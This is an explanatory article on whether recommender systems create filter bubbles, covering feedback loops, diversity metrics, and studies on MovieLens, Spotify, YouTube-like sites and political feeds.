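# Filter bubbles in recommender systems, and whether serendipity or emotion-based recommendation can counter them

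## What a filter bubble is and how a recommender could produce one

A filter bubble forms when a recommender system narrows what a person sees, chooses or prefers. A recommender system is software that predicts which items a person will want and ranks them accordingly. Such systems order the posts on a social network, the next video on YouTube, the products on a shop's front page and, on some sites, the news. Because the predictions are based on past behaviour, a system may keep supplying more of what a person has already picked and leave less room for anything else. Eli Pariser, an American activist and technology entrepreneur, named this worry in his 2011 book *The Filter Bubble*. Researchers have since looked for filter bubbles in films, music, news, shopping and politics. Their results conflict, largely because they have measured different things under the same name.

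### How a recommender picks items

A recommender starts with evidence of a user's tastes. *Filter Bubbles in Recommender Systems* (Areeb, Nadeem and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes explicit feedback (ratings and comments the system asks for) from implicit feedback (clicks, purchases and page visits it records without asking).

Two families of methods turn this evidence into predictions. Content-based filtering compares the features of items, so someone who has watched several clips tagged "baking" gets more clips with that tag. Collaborative filtering uses records of who chose which items, not what the items are about. *Understanding Echo Chambers in Recommender Systems* (Hassani Saissi, Idrissi and Zellou, 2025) describes a user-based form, which finds people with similar records and recommends what they liked, and an item-based form, which recommends items that tend to please the same people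 as the items already chosen. Commercial services usually combine both families.

Content-based and collaborative filtering both tend to recommend familiar things. Content-based filtering uses only the features of a user's past choices. Collaborative filtering can jump between subjects, since people who like baking may also like astronomy, but it draws on the choices of people selected for their similar tastes.

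The system then gives each candidate item a score, often an estimate of engagement such as the chance of a click or the likely viewing time, and shows the items with the highest scores. This step doesn't reward variety, so if the ten highest-scoring clips are all about bread, all ten go into the feed.

### The feedback loop

A single list of this kind is merely repetitive. The filter bubble argument depends on a feedback loop, in which the person picks something from the list, the system logs the choice, the operator retrains the model on the enlarged log, and the retrained model produces the next list. The model therefore learns from choices that its own earlier lists made possible. *Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a viewer who watches a few anime clips, gets more anime, leaves more signs of liking it, and after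 several rounds sees hardly any travel or science.

Even a slight preference can drive the loop, as an invented example shows. Mara opens an app that shows her 60 short clips a day. On the first day the app has no data on her, so it shows 20 clips each on cooking, travel and science. She likes all three subjects but slightly prefers cooking, and the app records that she finishes 15 of the cooking clips, 10 of the travel clips and 10 of the science clips.

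Suppose the app fills each day's feed in the same proportions as the clips Mara finished the day before. Cooking made up 15 of the 35 clips she finished on day one, or 43%, so it gets 26 of the sixty places on day two. Her habits stay the same, but she now has more cooking clips to finish, so cooking's share grows to 53% on day three, 63% on day four and 79% on day six. On day eleven, 58 of the sixty clips are about cooking, and travel and science have one each. Each round multiplies the odds of cooking against everything else by 0.75 ÷ 0.5, or 1.5. A weaker preference for cooking would lead to the same result more slowly.

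The problem is that the rule counts the clips Mara finished without considering how many of each kind she was shown. Areeb and colleagues call this distortion presentation or exposure bias, meaning that feedback is skewed towards whatever the system has already shown people. If the rule used her completion rates instead (75%, 50% and 50%), cooking would settle at 43% of the feed. Correcting the bias is not enough if the app then shows only the highest-scoring clips, because cooking has the best completion rate and would fill the feed on day two. Designers can counter that with exploration, which means showing items the person might or might not like, partly to find out whether they do.

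Mara's app, meanwhile, looks like a success. She finished 35 clips on the first day and finishes about 44 on the eleventh.

Real loops are messier, and few outsiders can observe one, so many researchers simulate them. Yang and colleagues used language models as shoppers, with 5,000 choosing office products and 20,000 choosing toys. The simulation ran for 15 rounds of recommending, choosing and retraining. It compared older recommenders, which give every item its own ID and score it, with newer generative ones, which describe each item as a short string of codes and generate the next item's codes one by one. The generative systems generally narrowed exposure less, though the range of codes they produced could still shrink over the rounds. Each simulated shopper had to pick something from every list, so none could get bored and leave as a real person would. Pappalardo, Ferragina and colleagues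 (2024), in *A survey on the impact of AI-based recommenders on human behaviours*, warn that simulations in general rest on heavy assumptions and need not match what happens on a real service.

### What Pariser claimed

Pariser's book opens with an example from online search, which Bruns (2019) retells in *Filter bubble*. In the spring of 2010, while the Deepwater Horizon well was leaking oil into the Gulf of Mexico, two friends of Pariser's with similar backgrounds searched for "BP". One got investment information and the other got news. Pariser generalised from cases like this in an extract from the book that Outlook Business published as *Cause for Concern*. He argued that online filters extrapolate from what a person has done and what similar people like, and together create "a unique universe of information for each of us". He granted that people have always favoured media that suit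 them, but held that the new filters differ because each person is alone inside the bubble and cannot see it.

The anecdote has not held up well as evidence about search engines. Bruns cites three 2018 studies of news searches in the United States and Germany, in which people with different politics and interests got largely overlapping results. By then Pariser and most other writers had shifted the claim to social media feeds, where personalisation goes further.

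*Are We Studying the Same Filter Bubble?* (Albert, Leysen and colleagues, 2026) identifies several distinct worries in Pariser's book. One is a loss of discovery, with "less room for the chance encounters that bring insight and learning". In an interview with The Marginalian (2011), Pariser described this as getting "the same stuff, over and over again". Another is that people see their own views confirmed, which Pariser called a kind of autopropaganda. A third is that stories about sex, power and gossip have an advantage in any system driven by clicks.

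These worries do not always apply together. Mara's feed has lost almost all chance of discovery, but it does not confirm any of her opinions. A feed full of scandals involving every political party would favor attention-grabbing material while staying politically mixed. A reader could also get a wide range of subjects, each from a single political angle. Evidence for one worry is therefore weak evidence for the others, and a remedy for one may not help with the rest.

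### Selective exposure and echo chambers

Long before software did it for them, people picked content that fit their views or interests, a tendency communication researchers call selective exposure. During the 1940 American election campaign, Democrats and Republicans mostly encountered their own party's campaign material. *Should we worry about filter bubbles?* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, Trilling and colleagues, 2016) cites that case and distinguishes self-selected personalisation, in which people choose like-minded content, from pre-selected personalisation, in which a website or algorithm chooses for them, often without their knowledge. The fear of filter bubbles is about pre-selected personalisation.

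An echo chamber is a social group whose members mostly hear their own views repeated. Pappalardo and colleagues treat it as a property of a whole system of people, and a filter bubble as an effect on one individual. Albert and colleagues argue that users drive the narrowing in selective exposure and echo chambers, through their preferences and choice of company, while the recommender is the main cause of a filter bubble, even if users contribute.

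Mara finishes cooking clips more often than other clips, which is selective exposure. Even if her feed showed every topic equally, cooking would still make up 43% of what she finished, and that share would stay the same each day. The recommender causes the rise above 43%. If she joined a forum of bakers who only agreed with one another, she would be in an echo chamber, with or without an algorithm.

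Nobody on a real service sees an even feed for comparison, so it is hard to separate the recommender's effect from that of users' own choices. *Deconstructing the Filter Bubble* (2019), by Aridor, Goncalves and Sikdar, simulates users who are unsure what they will like. These users consumed increasingly similar items even without recommendations. Adding a recommender reduced the narrowing within each user's consumption but made users more like one another. Without a comparison group, a researcher could easily have blamed the recommender for the narrowing.

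Hassani Saissi and colleagues treat the filter bubble and the echo chamber as one phenomenon. Bruns distinguishes them, proposing that an echo chamber arises when people choose to connect with one another to the exclusion of outsiders, and a filter bubble when they choose to communicate with one another to the exclusion of outsiders. Neither of Bruns's definitions involves an algorithm, so researchers could reject "filter bubbles" in this sense without examining a recommender.

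### Three measurements under one name

Albert and colleagues studied what researchers measure when they report on filter bubbles. They searched four databases and found 626 separate papers, 116 of which met their criteria. They coded these in rounds of ten, stopped after 40 when new papers no longer added new ideas, and then checked the resulting scheme against seven later papers. They found three recurring patterns.

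Some studies look for narrower exposure in the recommender's output. In earlier work, for example, members of the team examined the topics and political range of the articles that two news websites recommended. Other studies look for narrower behaviour in what people click, watch or buy. *Filter Bubble or Homogenization?* (Anwar and colleagues, 2024), for instance, defines a user's diversity as the variance of the genres the user consumes. A third group looks for reinforced preferences, a change in what people want or believe. For example, Gausen and colleagues (2022) compared four algorithms over repeated rounds in which users also influenced one another. A single study can measure more than one of these effects.

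Applied to Mara, the three approaches give different answers about the same eleven days.

| What a study could measure | Day 1 | Day 11 |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure: cooking as a share of the clips shown | 33% | 97% |
| Behaviour: cooking as a share of the clips finished | 43% | 98% |
| Preference: chance that she finishes a cooking clip / another clip | 75% / 50% | 75% / 50% |

A study of exposure can find a severe filter bubble where a study of preferences finds none, and both can be right, because exposure, behaviour and preferences do not always narrow together. People can ignore what a feed shows them or get their news and music elsewhere, so their overall behaviour can stay varied even when one service shows them a narrow range. They can also pick the same thing every time from a varied list, which narrows their behaviour but not their exposure. It takes time to establish whether repeated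 exposure changes what a person wants. Albert and colleagues note that every study of reinforced preferences in their sample tracked repeated exchanges between user and system, while many of the other papers modelled only one exchange, which cannot reveal a feedback loop.

The behavioural measure is also complicated because variety can be measured within a user or between users. Anwar and colleagues define variety between users as the variance of the users' average genres. For example, if genres are on a scale from 1 to 5 and two viewers each watch genres 1 and 5 equally, the variance within each viewer is 4, but both average 3, so the variance between them is zero. If one watches only genre 1 and the other only genre 5, the variance within each viewer is zero and the variance between them is 4. The second pair fits Pariser's picture of separate universes. A finding of "more similar users"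 would fit the first pair, even though each of those viewers has varied habits.

### Why the reviews disagree

Several teams have reviewed the evidence and reached opposite conclusions. Zuiderveen Borgesius and colleagues found in 2016 that no empirical evidence justified strong worry. They were writing about news and democracy, and their reasons largely reflected conditions at the time. News sites personalised little, most people in Europe still got their news from traditional sources such as public television, and algorithms were not yet good at guessing interests. They added that problems could arise if the technology improved and personalised news became people's main source. In 2019, Bruns also found scant evidence and thought the concept distracted from more important questions.

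Areeb and colleagues reviewed 34 papers and confidently concluded that the filter bubble exists in recommender systems, but their own tally does not support that confidence. Their table lists four studies that found a filter bubble by experiment, two that found none, and 27 that assumed one (the accompanying text gives somewhat different counts). The selection rules help explain the imbalance, because the team looked for papers proposing a solution to filter bubbles, and people who propose a solution have usually taken the problem for granted. The two papers that found no filter bubble do little more to settle the question. One found that customers of an online music service bought things more similar to one another's after following recommendations, which doesn't show whether each customer's own purchases became more or less varied. The other found that people were more pleased with recommendations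 they perceived as serendipitous. Hassani Saissi and colleagues, who reviewed 56 studies from 2019 to early 2025, also concluded that echo chambers and filter bubbles exist in recommender systems.

The largest count comes from *A Systematic Review of Echo Chamber Research* (Hartmann, Wang and colleagues, 2024), which covered 129 studies of social media. Of these, 69 supported the existence of echo chambers, 34 had mixed results and 25 found little or no support. The results depended heavily on method. Researchers who mapped networks of followers, retweets and likes tended to find clusters of like-minded people. Researchers who surveyed people about everything they read and watched tended not to, since someone whose online contacts all agree may still watch the evening news. Hartmann and colleagues use "echo chamber" to cover filter bubbles as well, but only eight of the 129 studies focused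 on recommender systems. The 69 supporting studies are therefore mostly evidence that like-minded people cluster online, and much weaker evidence that software causes the clustering.

Michiels, Leysen and colleagues (2022), in *What Are Filter Bubbles Really?*, attribute the contrasting findings on filter bubbles to the ambiguity of Pariser's thesis and call for a testable definition. Even with an agreed definition, it would be hard to prove that recommenders cause filter bubbles. Pappalardo and colleagues, who surveyed 144 articles, point out that observing users on a live platform rarely shows what caused their behaviour. Randomised experiments can, but they need the platform's cooperation, and people in the comparison group may still be influenced by other users who received recommendations.

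### Putting a number on variety

According to *Quantifying the Potential to Escape Filter Bubbles* (2025), many recent studies of recommenders identify a filter bubble by a fall in the diversity of recommended items over time. The simplest measure is the share of items in the most common category, which rises from 33% to 97% in Mara's feed. Another is entropy, which measures how evenly items are spread across categories. On a scale where an even mix scores 1, the entropy of her feed falls from 1 to 0.15. Two other measures use the distance between individual items.

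Intra-list diversity is the average distance between pairs of items in one recommended list. For a list L of k items, with d(i, j) as the distance between items i and j:

ILD(L) = (sum of d(i, j) over all pairs in L) ÷ (k(k − 1) ÷ 2)

The divisor is the number of pairs. The measure derives from the intra-list similarity of Ziegler, McNee and colleagues (2005). Their paper, *Improving recommendation lists through topic diversification*, found that more varied lists scored worse on average accuracy but left users more satisfied. *Intra-List Similarity and Human Diversity Perceptions of Recommendations* (2022) points out that the measure ignores order, so a list with its similar items grouped at the top scores the same as one that spreads them out.

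User-centric diversity is the average distance between the recommended items and what the person consumed before. For a history H of m items:

UCD(L, H) = (sum of d(i, h) over every i in L and every h in H) ÷ (k × m)

Both formulas need a distance. One option is to tag the items and take one minus the number of shared tags divided by the number of different tags on the two items together. Say that Mara has watched two clips, one tagged *cooking, Italy* and one tagged *cooking, baking*, and that the app now recommends three:

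- clip A, tagged *cooking, Italy*
- clip B, tagged *cooking, baking*
- clip C, tagged *travel, Italy*

A and B share one tag out of three, so their distance is 1 − 1/3 = 2/3. The same is true of A and C. B and C share no tags, so their distance is 1. Intra-list diversity is the average of these three distances, (2/3 + 2/3 + 1) ÷ 3 = 0.78. The distances from her history are 0 and 2/3 for clip A, 2/3 and 0 for clip B, and 2/3 and 1 for clip C. User-centric diversity is the average of these six distances, 3 ÷ 6 = 0.5.

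The list is fairly varied but only moderately new to Mara. By contrast, three clips all tagged *science, space* would have an intra-list diversity of 0, because their tags are identical, and a user-centric diversity of 1, because the topics are entirely new to her. A service that raises intra-list diversity may only be giving her a more varied mix of things she already knows.

Neither formula measures whether Mara would want the science clips. A recommendation is serendipitous if it is both unexpected and welcome to the person who gets it. Emotion-based recommendation can work in two opposing ways. Emotion matching means recommending items whose emotional tone resembles the person's mood or past choices, which could create a loop around a mood, as Mara's app did around cooking. Emotion diversification means choosing a list of items that evoke different emotions.

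## MovieLens and Spotify: whether recommendations narrow taste

Services that recommend films and music keep long records of what each person picked, so researchers can check whether real users narrow over time instead of simulating them. The main results conflict. On the film site MovieLens, users who followed recommendations kept a more varied diet of films than users who ignored them. On Spotify, listeners who got personal podcast suggestions spread their listening over fewer categories than listeners who got a list of popular podcasts. Much of the conflict comes from who the researchers compared with whom. (Whether political feeds narrow what people believe is a separate question.)

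### Film ratings on MovieLens

GroupLens, a research group at the University of Minnesota, runs MovieLens, a non-commercial website where people rate films and get predictions of which others they will like. In *Exploring the filter bubble* (2014), Tien Nguyen and four co-authors used MovieLens records for what they believed was the first measurement of the filter bubble in the content that individual users see. Nguyen (2014) explained the method in a post on the group's website.

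The team left out each user's first 15 ratings, because MovieLens had picked those films to learn their tastes. They also dropped the following three months, since new members often rate films they saw before joining, and both the user and the system need time to learn. They split each person's remaining ratings into blocks of ten consecutive ratings.

The MovieLens study measured variety with the tag genome, a data set that scores how strongly each of a long list of tags applies to each film. Films with similar scores are similar in content. The usual method is to treat two films as similar when the same people rate them alike, but this reveals little about their content.

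The team then sorted users by how often they followed the site's recommendations. The following group had done so in at least half of their rating blocks, and the ignoring group had never done so. The team excluded everyone in between. It compared the average variety of each group's films at the beginning and end of its members' histories, and compared the two groups at both points.

The films that MovieLens recommended became slightly less varied as people rated more, and so did the films that people rated. This happened both to people who followed the recommendations and to people who ignored them, but the range narrowed less for the followers, who also gave higher ratings. Nguyen concluded that narrowing "is just the natural state of developing preferences" and that a recommender can slow it down.

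Users chose for themselves whether to follow the recommendations, however, and people who take a website's advice may differ from people who don't. A man who already loves westerns might use MovieLens as a diary, ignoring its recommendations and rating more westerns, while a woman who joins because she has run out of ideas might follow them and rate all sorts of films. The gap between the two could be just as wide if the recommendations had no effect on either of them. Comparing the groups at the start reveals any existing difference, but it can't show how each group would have changed without the recommendations.

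Nguyen's later dissertation, *Enhancing User Experience With Recommender Systems Beyond Prediction Accuracies* (2016), adds that people who followed recommendations got more varied ones than people who did not. Following recommendations may make a person's record more varied, which then makes the next list more varied, or curious people may already have varied records and so get varied lists. The data fit both explanations. The data also leave out anyone who gave up on MovieLens in the first few months, including people who left because the recommendations bored them.

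### A randomised test with podcasts

A field experiment avoids self-selection by randomly assigning which recommendations people get. *The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (Holtz, Carterette and colleagues, 2020) analysed one that Spotify ran in seventeen countries from 18 April to 2 May 2019. The experiment covered 852,937 paying subscribers who had never streamed or followed a podcast on Spotify. Most of the paper's authors worked at the company.

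All participants saw a row of ten suggestions labelled "Podcasts to Try" near the top of the app's home screen. For one group, a neural network chose the ten by predicting which podcasts each person would follow, based on their music listening and demographic details. The other group saw the ten most popular podcasts among users of the same gender, age band and country. Both groups therefore had a recommender, and the test compared a personalized one with a cruder one based on popularity.

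Personalized suggestions raised the average number of podcast streams per user by 28.90%. Almost all of the increase came from people who would not otherwise have tried a podcast, who streamed about 1.5 each. People who would have streamed podcasts with or without personalized suggestions streamed very slightly fewer with them.

For variety, Holtz and colleagues used the Shannon entropy of each person's streams across podcast categories:

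H = −(sum over categories of s × ln s)

Here s is the share of a person's streams in a category. Spotify had thirteen podcast categories, such as comedy, true crime and sport, and when a podcast had more than one, the team divided each stream equally among them. Among people who streamed at least one podcast, average entropy was 11.51% lower in the group that received personalized recommendations.

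Holtz and colleagues do not treat that figure as a causal effect on individuals, because the people who streamed in the two groups are not comparable. Newcomers alone could pull the average down. Suppose that 100 people stream podcasts from the popular list, with an average entropy of 0.40. With the personal list, the same 100 people stream, plus 13 others who each try one podcast in one category and so have an entropy of zero. The average drops to 40 ÷ 113 = 0.354, which is 11.5% lower, although none of the original 100 has changed. This invented case is extreme, but the real newcomers also streamed very little. When the team counted everyone, scoring people who streamed nothing as zero, the personal list raised average entropy because it led more people to listen.

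The experiment also had no feedback loop. Spotify chose the ten suggestions using data gathered beforehand and never updated them, and the row disappeared once a person had streamed or followed any podcast. The result therefore applies to a nudge given when people start on a new kind of content, and can't show whether years of retraining would narrow their listening further. Holtz and colleagues did see some effect on streams from parts of the app the experiment hadn't changed, which suggests that early suggestions can influence what people later look for on their own.

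### How listeners can narrow while the audience spreads out

Personalized recommendations raised diversity across listeners by 5.96%, even though the average listener's own range was smaller. Both can happen at once. For example, four imaginary listeners might each stream the same four genres once. If each instead streamed two genres twice, and no two listeners shared a genre, each listener's range would fall from four genres to two while the group's would rise from four to eight.

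| | Popular list | Personal list |
|---|---|---|
| Listener 1 | 2 comedy, 2 true crime | 3 comedy, 1 true crime |
| Listener 2 | 2 comedy, 2 true crime | 3 true crime, 1 sport |
| Listener 3 | 2 comedy, 2 true crime | 3 sport, 1 stories |
| Listener 4 | 2 comedy, 2 true crime | 3 stories, 1 comedy |
| Entropy of each listener's streams | 0.69 | 0.56 |
| Entropy of all 16 streams together | 0.69 | 1.39 |

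With the popular list, everyone divides their time between the same two podcast categories. With the personal list, each listener leans heavily towards one category, so individual entropy falls by about a fifth and each person hears a narrower mix. But listeners' favourites differ, so the sixteen streams together cover four categories evenly instead of two.

These results depend heavily on the comparison list. It showed everyone of the same gender, age band and country the same ten popular podcasts, which made their listening alike. Compared with a home screen with no suggestions, the personal list might have looked different on both counts.

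Individual diversity can also rise while aggregate diversity falls. Holtz and colleagues describe a platform with four users, each of whom consumes a different item: A, B, C or D. A recommender then gets all four to consume both A and B. Each person's range doubles from one item to two, while the platform's range halves from four items to two. Many earlier studies of online sales suggest this pattern.

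Two other field experiments from 2019, cited by Holtz and colleagues, also produced conflicting results. Claussen and colleagues found that personalisation reduced individual diversity, even in parts of the website that were not personalised. Lee and Hosanagar found that a recommender left individual diversity unchanged or slightly higher but reduced diversity across users. Holtz and colleagues attribute their disagreement with Lee and Hosanagar to differences in measures, algorithms and settings. That is plausible, and it means that no single experiment can settle how recommenders in general affect taste.

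### Songs people choose and songs Spotify chooses

Anderson, Maystre and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithmic Effects on the Diversity of Consumption on Spotify*, studied a much larger dataset, covering more than 100 million paying users who played songs about 70 billion times in four weeks of July 2019. Most of their work is observational. They divided listening into organic streams, which come from a user's searches, saved collections or other users' playlists, and programmed streams, which come from personalised playlists such as Discover Weekly, curated playlists and automatic radio stations.

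They judged how similar songs are from more than 850 million playlists, most of them made by users. A program placed each song as a point in a space with 40 dimensions, so that songs that often appear in the same playlist lie close together. A listener's generalist-specialist score is the average cosine similarity between the songs played and the centre of all that person's listening:

GS = (sum over songs of w × cos(song, centre)) ÷ (sum of w)

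Here w is the number of times the person played the song. A high score means narrow listening, unlike in the diversity measures above. Someone who plays only one song scores 1. Someone who plays two songs whose positions are at right angles to each other scores 0.71 if they play both equally often, and 0.79 if they play one three times as often as the other.

Entropy calculated over individual songs doesn't account for how similar the songs are. As Anderson and colleagues point out, someone who alternates between two Beatles songs has the same entropy as someone who alternates between a funk song and a Gregorian chant. The second listener is more adventurous, and the generalist-specialist score reflects that.

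On Spotify, organic listening, in which users chose the music themselves, was typically much more diverse than programmed listening. People whose listening broadened over time tended to shift from programmed to organic streams. Among users who played similar numbers of songs, generalists were up to 25 percentage points less likely than specialists to leave Spotify, and up to 35 points more likely to become paying subscribers.

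These are associations, and each has an obvious alternative explanation. A radio station built around one song is supposed to stay close to it, and people may choose one when they want steady background music, so they might have listened just as narrowly without it. People who love music enough to explore widely may also be more willing to pay for a music service, so giving specialists more varied playlists might not help Spotify keep more of them as customers.

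The programmed category also mixes human and algorithmic choices, since it includes curated playlists. *Follow the Guides* (2021), a study of listeners on the rival service Deezer, separated the two and found that algorithmic and editorial recommendations might play opposite roles. It also found that the relationship between recommendation and diversity depended on the type of user.

Anderson and colleagues did run one randomised experiment, though on the different question of how the two kinds of listener respond to recommendations. They found that ranking songs by relevance worked for both but mattered much more to specialists. This gives a streaming service an awkward choice, because recommending the closest match pleases people immediately, especially those with narrow tastes, but the customers who stay longest tend to have broad tastes.

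### Why people might narrow without a recommender

The narrowing among MovieLens users who ignored all recommendations must have some other cause. *Deconstructing the Filter Bubble*, by Aridor, Goncalves and Sikdar, offers one in a model that does not involve algorithms. The model assumes that people do not know how much they will like something until they have tried it, and that they expect similar things to be about equally good.

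In the model, the value of item n to person i is

x(i, n) = v(i, n) + β × v(n)

where v(i, n) is the person's own taste for the item, v(n) is a shared value that the item has for everyone, and β sets how much the shared part counts. A person's beliefs about two items are correlated by ρ raised to the power of the distance between them. When ρ is zero, trying one item reveals nothing about any other. When ρ is close to one, it reveals a lot about close neighbours and less about distant items.

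The paper's worked example has four items in a ring, which can be pictured as films. Item 0 is a heist film, its neighbours (items 1 and 3) are a spy film and a detective film, and item 2, on the far side, is a musical. At the start, the viewer expects a value of 0 from each film, with a variance of 1, and ρ is 0.5. She picks the heist film arbitrarily and finds it is worth 0.5 to her. She now expects 0.25 from the spy and detective films and only 0.125 from the musical. She is also more certain about the spy and detective films, whose variance falls to 0.75, than about the musical, whose variance falls only to 0.94, so she will watch the spy or detective film next.

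Suppose she disliked the heist film, at −0.5. She expects −0.25 from the other thrillers and −0.125 from the musical, so if she cares only about expected value she will choose the musical. But many people dislike uncertainty, which the model represents by subtracting half the variance times a caution parameter, γ. At γ = 2 the thrillers come to −0.25 − 0.75 = −1.00 and the musical to −0.125 − 0.94 = −1.06. She watches another thriller, even though she disliked the last one, because she is less uncertain about it. This happens whenever γ is above 4/3.

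Good experiences therefore keep everyone close to what they know, and bad experiences keep cautious people there too. Aridor and colleagues simulated users who each picked 20 of 200 items, and measured the distance between consecutive picks. Whenever the values of nearby items were correlated (ρ above zero), users without recommendations moved the shortest distance between picks, and this effect grew with both ρ and risk aversion (γ). When ρ was zero, users' choices did not narrow and recommendations did not affect the distance.

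The recommender in the model gives users information about each item's shared value. This helps them judge films unlike any they have seen, so their picks become more varied. It also steers everyone towards the same good films, so users become more alike, especially when β is large. Even if the recommender could always name the best remaining item for each person, users' picks would be less varied than if ρ were zero, because people who like one thriller tend to like others.

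A recommendation broadens choice when it gives people information they could not have guessed. Aridor and colleagues use the example of someone who has just enjoyed the action film *John Wick* and already expects to like the sequel, so recommending it adds almost nothing. Similarly, a recommender that kept describing films close to the user's past choices would reduce uncertainty only about films like those, and could narrow a cautious person's picks. The simulated recommender never does this. It has every shared value from the start and does not learn from clicks, so the loop that took over Mara's feed cannot arise.

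This helps to reconcile the model with Spotify's experiment. The list of popular podcasts resembles the simulated recommender more closely than the personal list does, since it recommends what many people like. Listeners who saw the popular list had, on average, broader individual habits and were more like one another, as the model predicts. Those who saw the personal list, which was based on their own records, had narrower habits on average and were less alike. The match is only suggestive, given the doubts about the figure for individual habits.

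The central premise, that recommendations work by changing what people believe about items, can be tested. Aridor, Gonçalves and colleagues (2021) planned a long-running field experiment on MovieLens that would randomise which films each user saw and which the site recommended, to separate the ways recommendations influence choice. Because the design compares films for the same user, it removes the self-selection in Nguyen's comparison of users who followed recommendations with users who ignored them.

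*A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2025) started from more recent shopping data, the Amazon purchases of 2,191 people, and retrained several recommenders on the choices of simulated shoppers. At each purchase, a shopper either took something from the recommended list or chose independently. Here too, individual shoppers spread their purchases more evenly over time, mainly those who bought a medium or large amount, while demand across the whole shop concentrated on fewer items. Whether shoppers also became more alike depended on the recommender.

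This study adds the retraining that the Spotify experiment lacked, but its shoppers' independent choices follow a formula, with 40% of the options coming from globally popular items, 40% from the shopper's own past favourites and 20% from unfamiliar items. Its measure of individual diversity also ignores how similar the purchases are. It is therefore not a randomised test of taste and can't overturn the result of one. Barlacchi and colleagues, summarising earlier work, cite both Spotify studies as evidence that recommendations reduce listening diversity over time, but Holtz and colleagues studied podcast beginners over two weeks, and Anderson and colleagues mostly compared kinds of listening without randomising them.

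### Whether users mind

Narrower taste is often not a loss in the model by Aridor and colleagues, although the discussion so far has assumed that it is. Among users without recommendations who were indifferent to risk, those with the most varied picks were worse off, because users usually jumped to a very different item after a disappointing one. Variety and satisfaction rose together only for cautious users who received recommendations.

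Most of the MovieLens users who gave an opinion on narrow recommendations in one small study were similarly relaxed about them. Sun, Akella and colleagues (2023) interviewed 17 active users for *Interactive Content Diversity and User Exploration in Online Movie Recommenders*. Twelve of the 16 who answered felt that the site had at some point "pigeonholed" them, meaning that its suggestions were too narrow and too similar to what they had already seen. But of the ten who said how they felt about this, six were neutral and said that narrow or broad recommendations could each be useful, depending on the situation. One disliked being pigeonholed and had tried to escape by switching algorithms, two preferred broad recommendations, and one doubted that the system could define similarity at all.

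The interviews are a small sample of enthusiasts, but they raise a difficulty for fixing filter bubbles by default. Ten of the 17 also hoped that MovieLens would suggest films they had never heard of but would enjoy.

Sun and colleagues then tested whether making broader recommendations easy to find would change users' behaviour. For six weeks in late 2022, they randomly gave 1,859 active users one of three versions of the site. One added a row of broad recommendations to the home page, and another added a similar row with a slider for choosing among five levels of diversity. The third was unchanged, but its users still read a notice that they might see different content, so that the notice alone could not explain differences between the groups. The team also split users at the median into diverse and non-diverse halves, based on the films they had rated in the past.

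To build the broad lists, the researchers sorted all the films into 24 clusters by their tag-genome scores and re-ranked each person's personalised suggestions. At the highest setting, every page of 24 films had one from each cluster. At the middle setting, the films came from 15 clusters, so users still got the existing algorithm's suggestions for them, but from a wider range.

The new versions changed how much people used the site more than what they watched. Non-diverse users with the slider logged in 8.3 times a month, against 5.7 with the unchanged version. Diverse users with the simple row rated an average of 13.4 films during the test, against 9.2. But diverse users with the slider added fewer films to their wish lists per session (0.69 against 1.03), as did diverse users who had seen the simple row in the three months after the test (0.52 against 0.88). Broad suggestions seem to have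 given diverse users fewer films they wanted to see, perhaps because they were already finding variety on their own.

The team reported no significant change in the variety of the films people rated. In the unchanged version, users from the non-diverse half rated slightly more varied films during the test than users from the diverse half (0.365 against 0.346 on the team's scale). This suggests either that the label does not describe a lasting trait or that six weeks of ratings are too few to measure it. The other differences are small, and the team made so many comparisons that some would look significant by chance.

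People rarely used the slider. Over six weeks, diverse users moved it 0.93 times on average and non-diverse users 0.67 times. In the survey afterwards, people were more satisfied with the plain row of broad suggestions than with the slider, even though a slider had been one of the most popular ideas in the interviews.

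## YouTube, Facebook and X: whether political feeds narrow what people see and believe

For a feed to create a political filter bubble, it has to show people mostly their own side, they have to watch or read mostly that side, and this has to change what they think. Experiments on YouTube, Facebook and Instagram have usually confirmed that recommendations change what people see and do, but have found little or no change in opinions. X is the main exception. Some users who switched to its algorithmic feed for seven weeks moved to the right on several issues, though not because it confined them to their own side.

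### An imitation YouTube

Outside researchers cannot alter YouTube's algorithm, so for *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) built a video site that imitated YouTube. They stocked it with real YouTube videos about a policy issue and YouTube's recommendations for them. Each participant began with a "seed" video that argued for one side, then chose each next video from four recommendations, for up to five videos. In the balanced version, two of the four recommendations agreed with the video just watched and two opposed it. In the slanted version, three agreed and one opposed, a heavier slant than YouTube's own.

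The four studies recruited 8,883 Americans. The first, in June 2021, was about gun control (2,583 people), and two in April 2022 were about the minimum wage (2,442 and 2,826). The fourth, in 2024, was a different kind of test with 1,032 people. In the first three, people answered questions about the policy a week before using the site and again straight afterwards, and the team averaged their answers into a score from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative). The team used the earlier answers to class people as liberal, moderate or conservative. Liberals and conservatives got a seed video from their own side, and moderates got one from a random side.

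The slanted recommendations changed what people watched. Compared with balanced lists, they raised the share of liberal videos that liberals picked by 6 percentage points and lowered the share that conservatives picked by 12 points. Opinions hardly moved, although the studies were large enough to detect shifts of 0.02 to 0.04 on the policy score. There were two exceptions, both in the third study. Conservatives ended up 0.03 more conservative with slanted lists than with balanced ones, and moderates who had started with a conservative video ended up 0.05 more conservative. The algorithm had no consistent effect on trust in the media or on hostility towards the other party.

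The slanted version was weaker than "three to one" suggests, because each list leaned toward the last video a person had watched, even if the first had leaned the other way. If someone starts with a conservative video and then clicks at random, the chance that the next video is conservative is 75%. Because she might pick the liberal one, after which the next list would lean liberal, the chance falls to 62.5% for the third video, 56% for the fourth and 53% for the fifth. Over the four choices this averages about 62%, against 50% with balanced lists. The 12-point gap amounts to roughly half a video per person, and replacing half of one video with its opposite would probably not change many minds about gun control.

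Liu and colleagues point out that people spent an average of 23 minutes on the site, while the median exposure in comparable experiments from the previous decade was 101 seconds. Some very short videos do shift opinions on entrenched issues. In their own study, moderates who got slanted lists ended up slightly more conservative after a conservative seed video than after a liberal one, so the questions could detect persuasion. But the material people watched differed much more between opposite seeds than between algorithms, so the seed effect does not show that the study could have detected the small push from the recommendations.

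The fourth study tested a stronger claim, that YouTube leads viewers to ever more extreme videos. The sociologist Zeynep Tufekci had argued this in *The New York Times* in 2018, and the idea is often called the rabbit hole. Participants watched a fixed sequence of videos on the minimum wage that either stayed equally extreme or became more extreme. The increase had no detectable effect on their opinions. The real recommendations that the team had collected did not get more extreme either, and extreme videos tended to lead to slightly milder ones.

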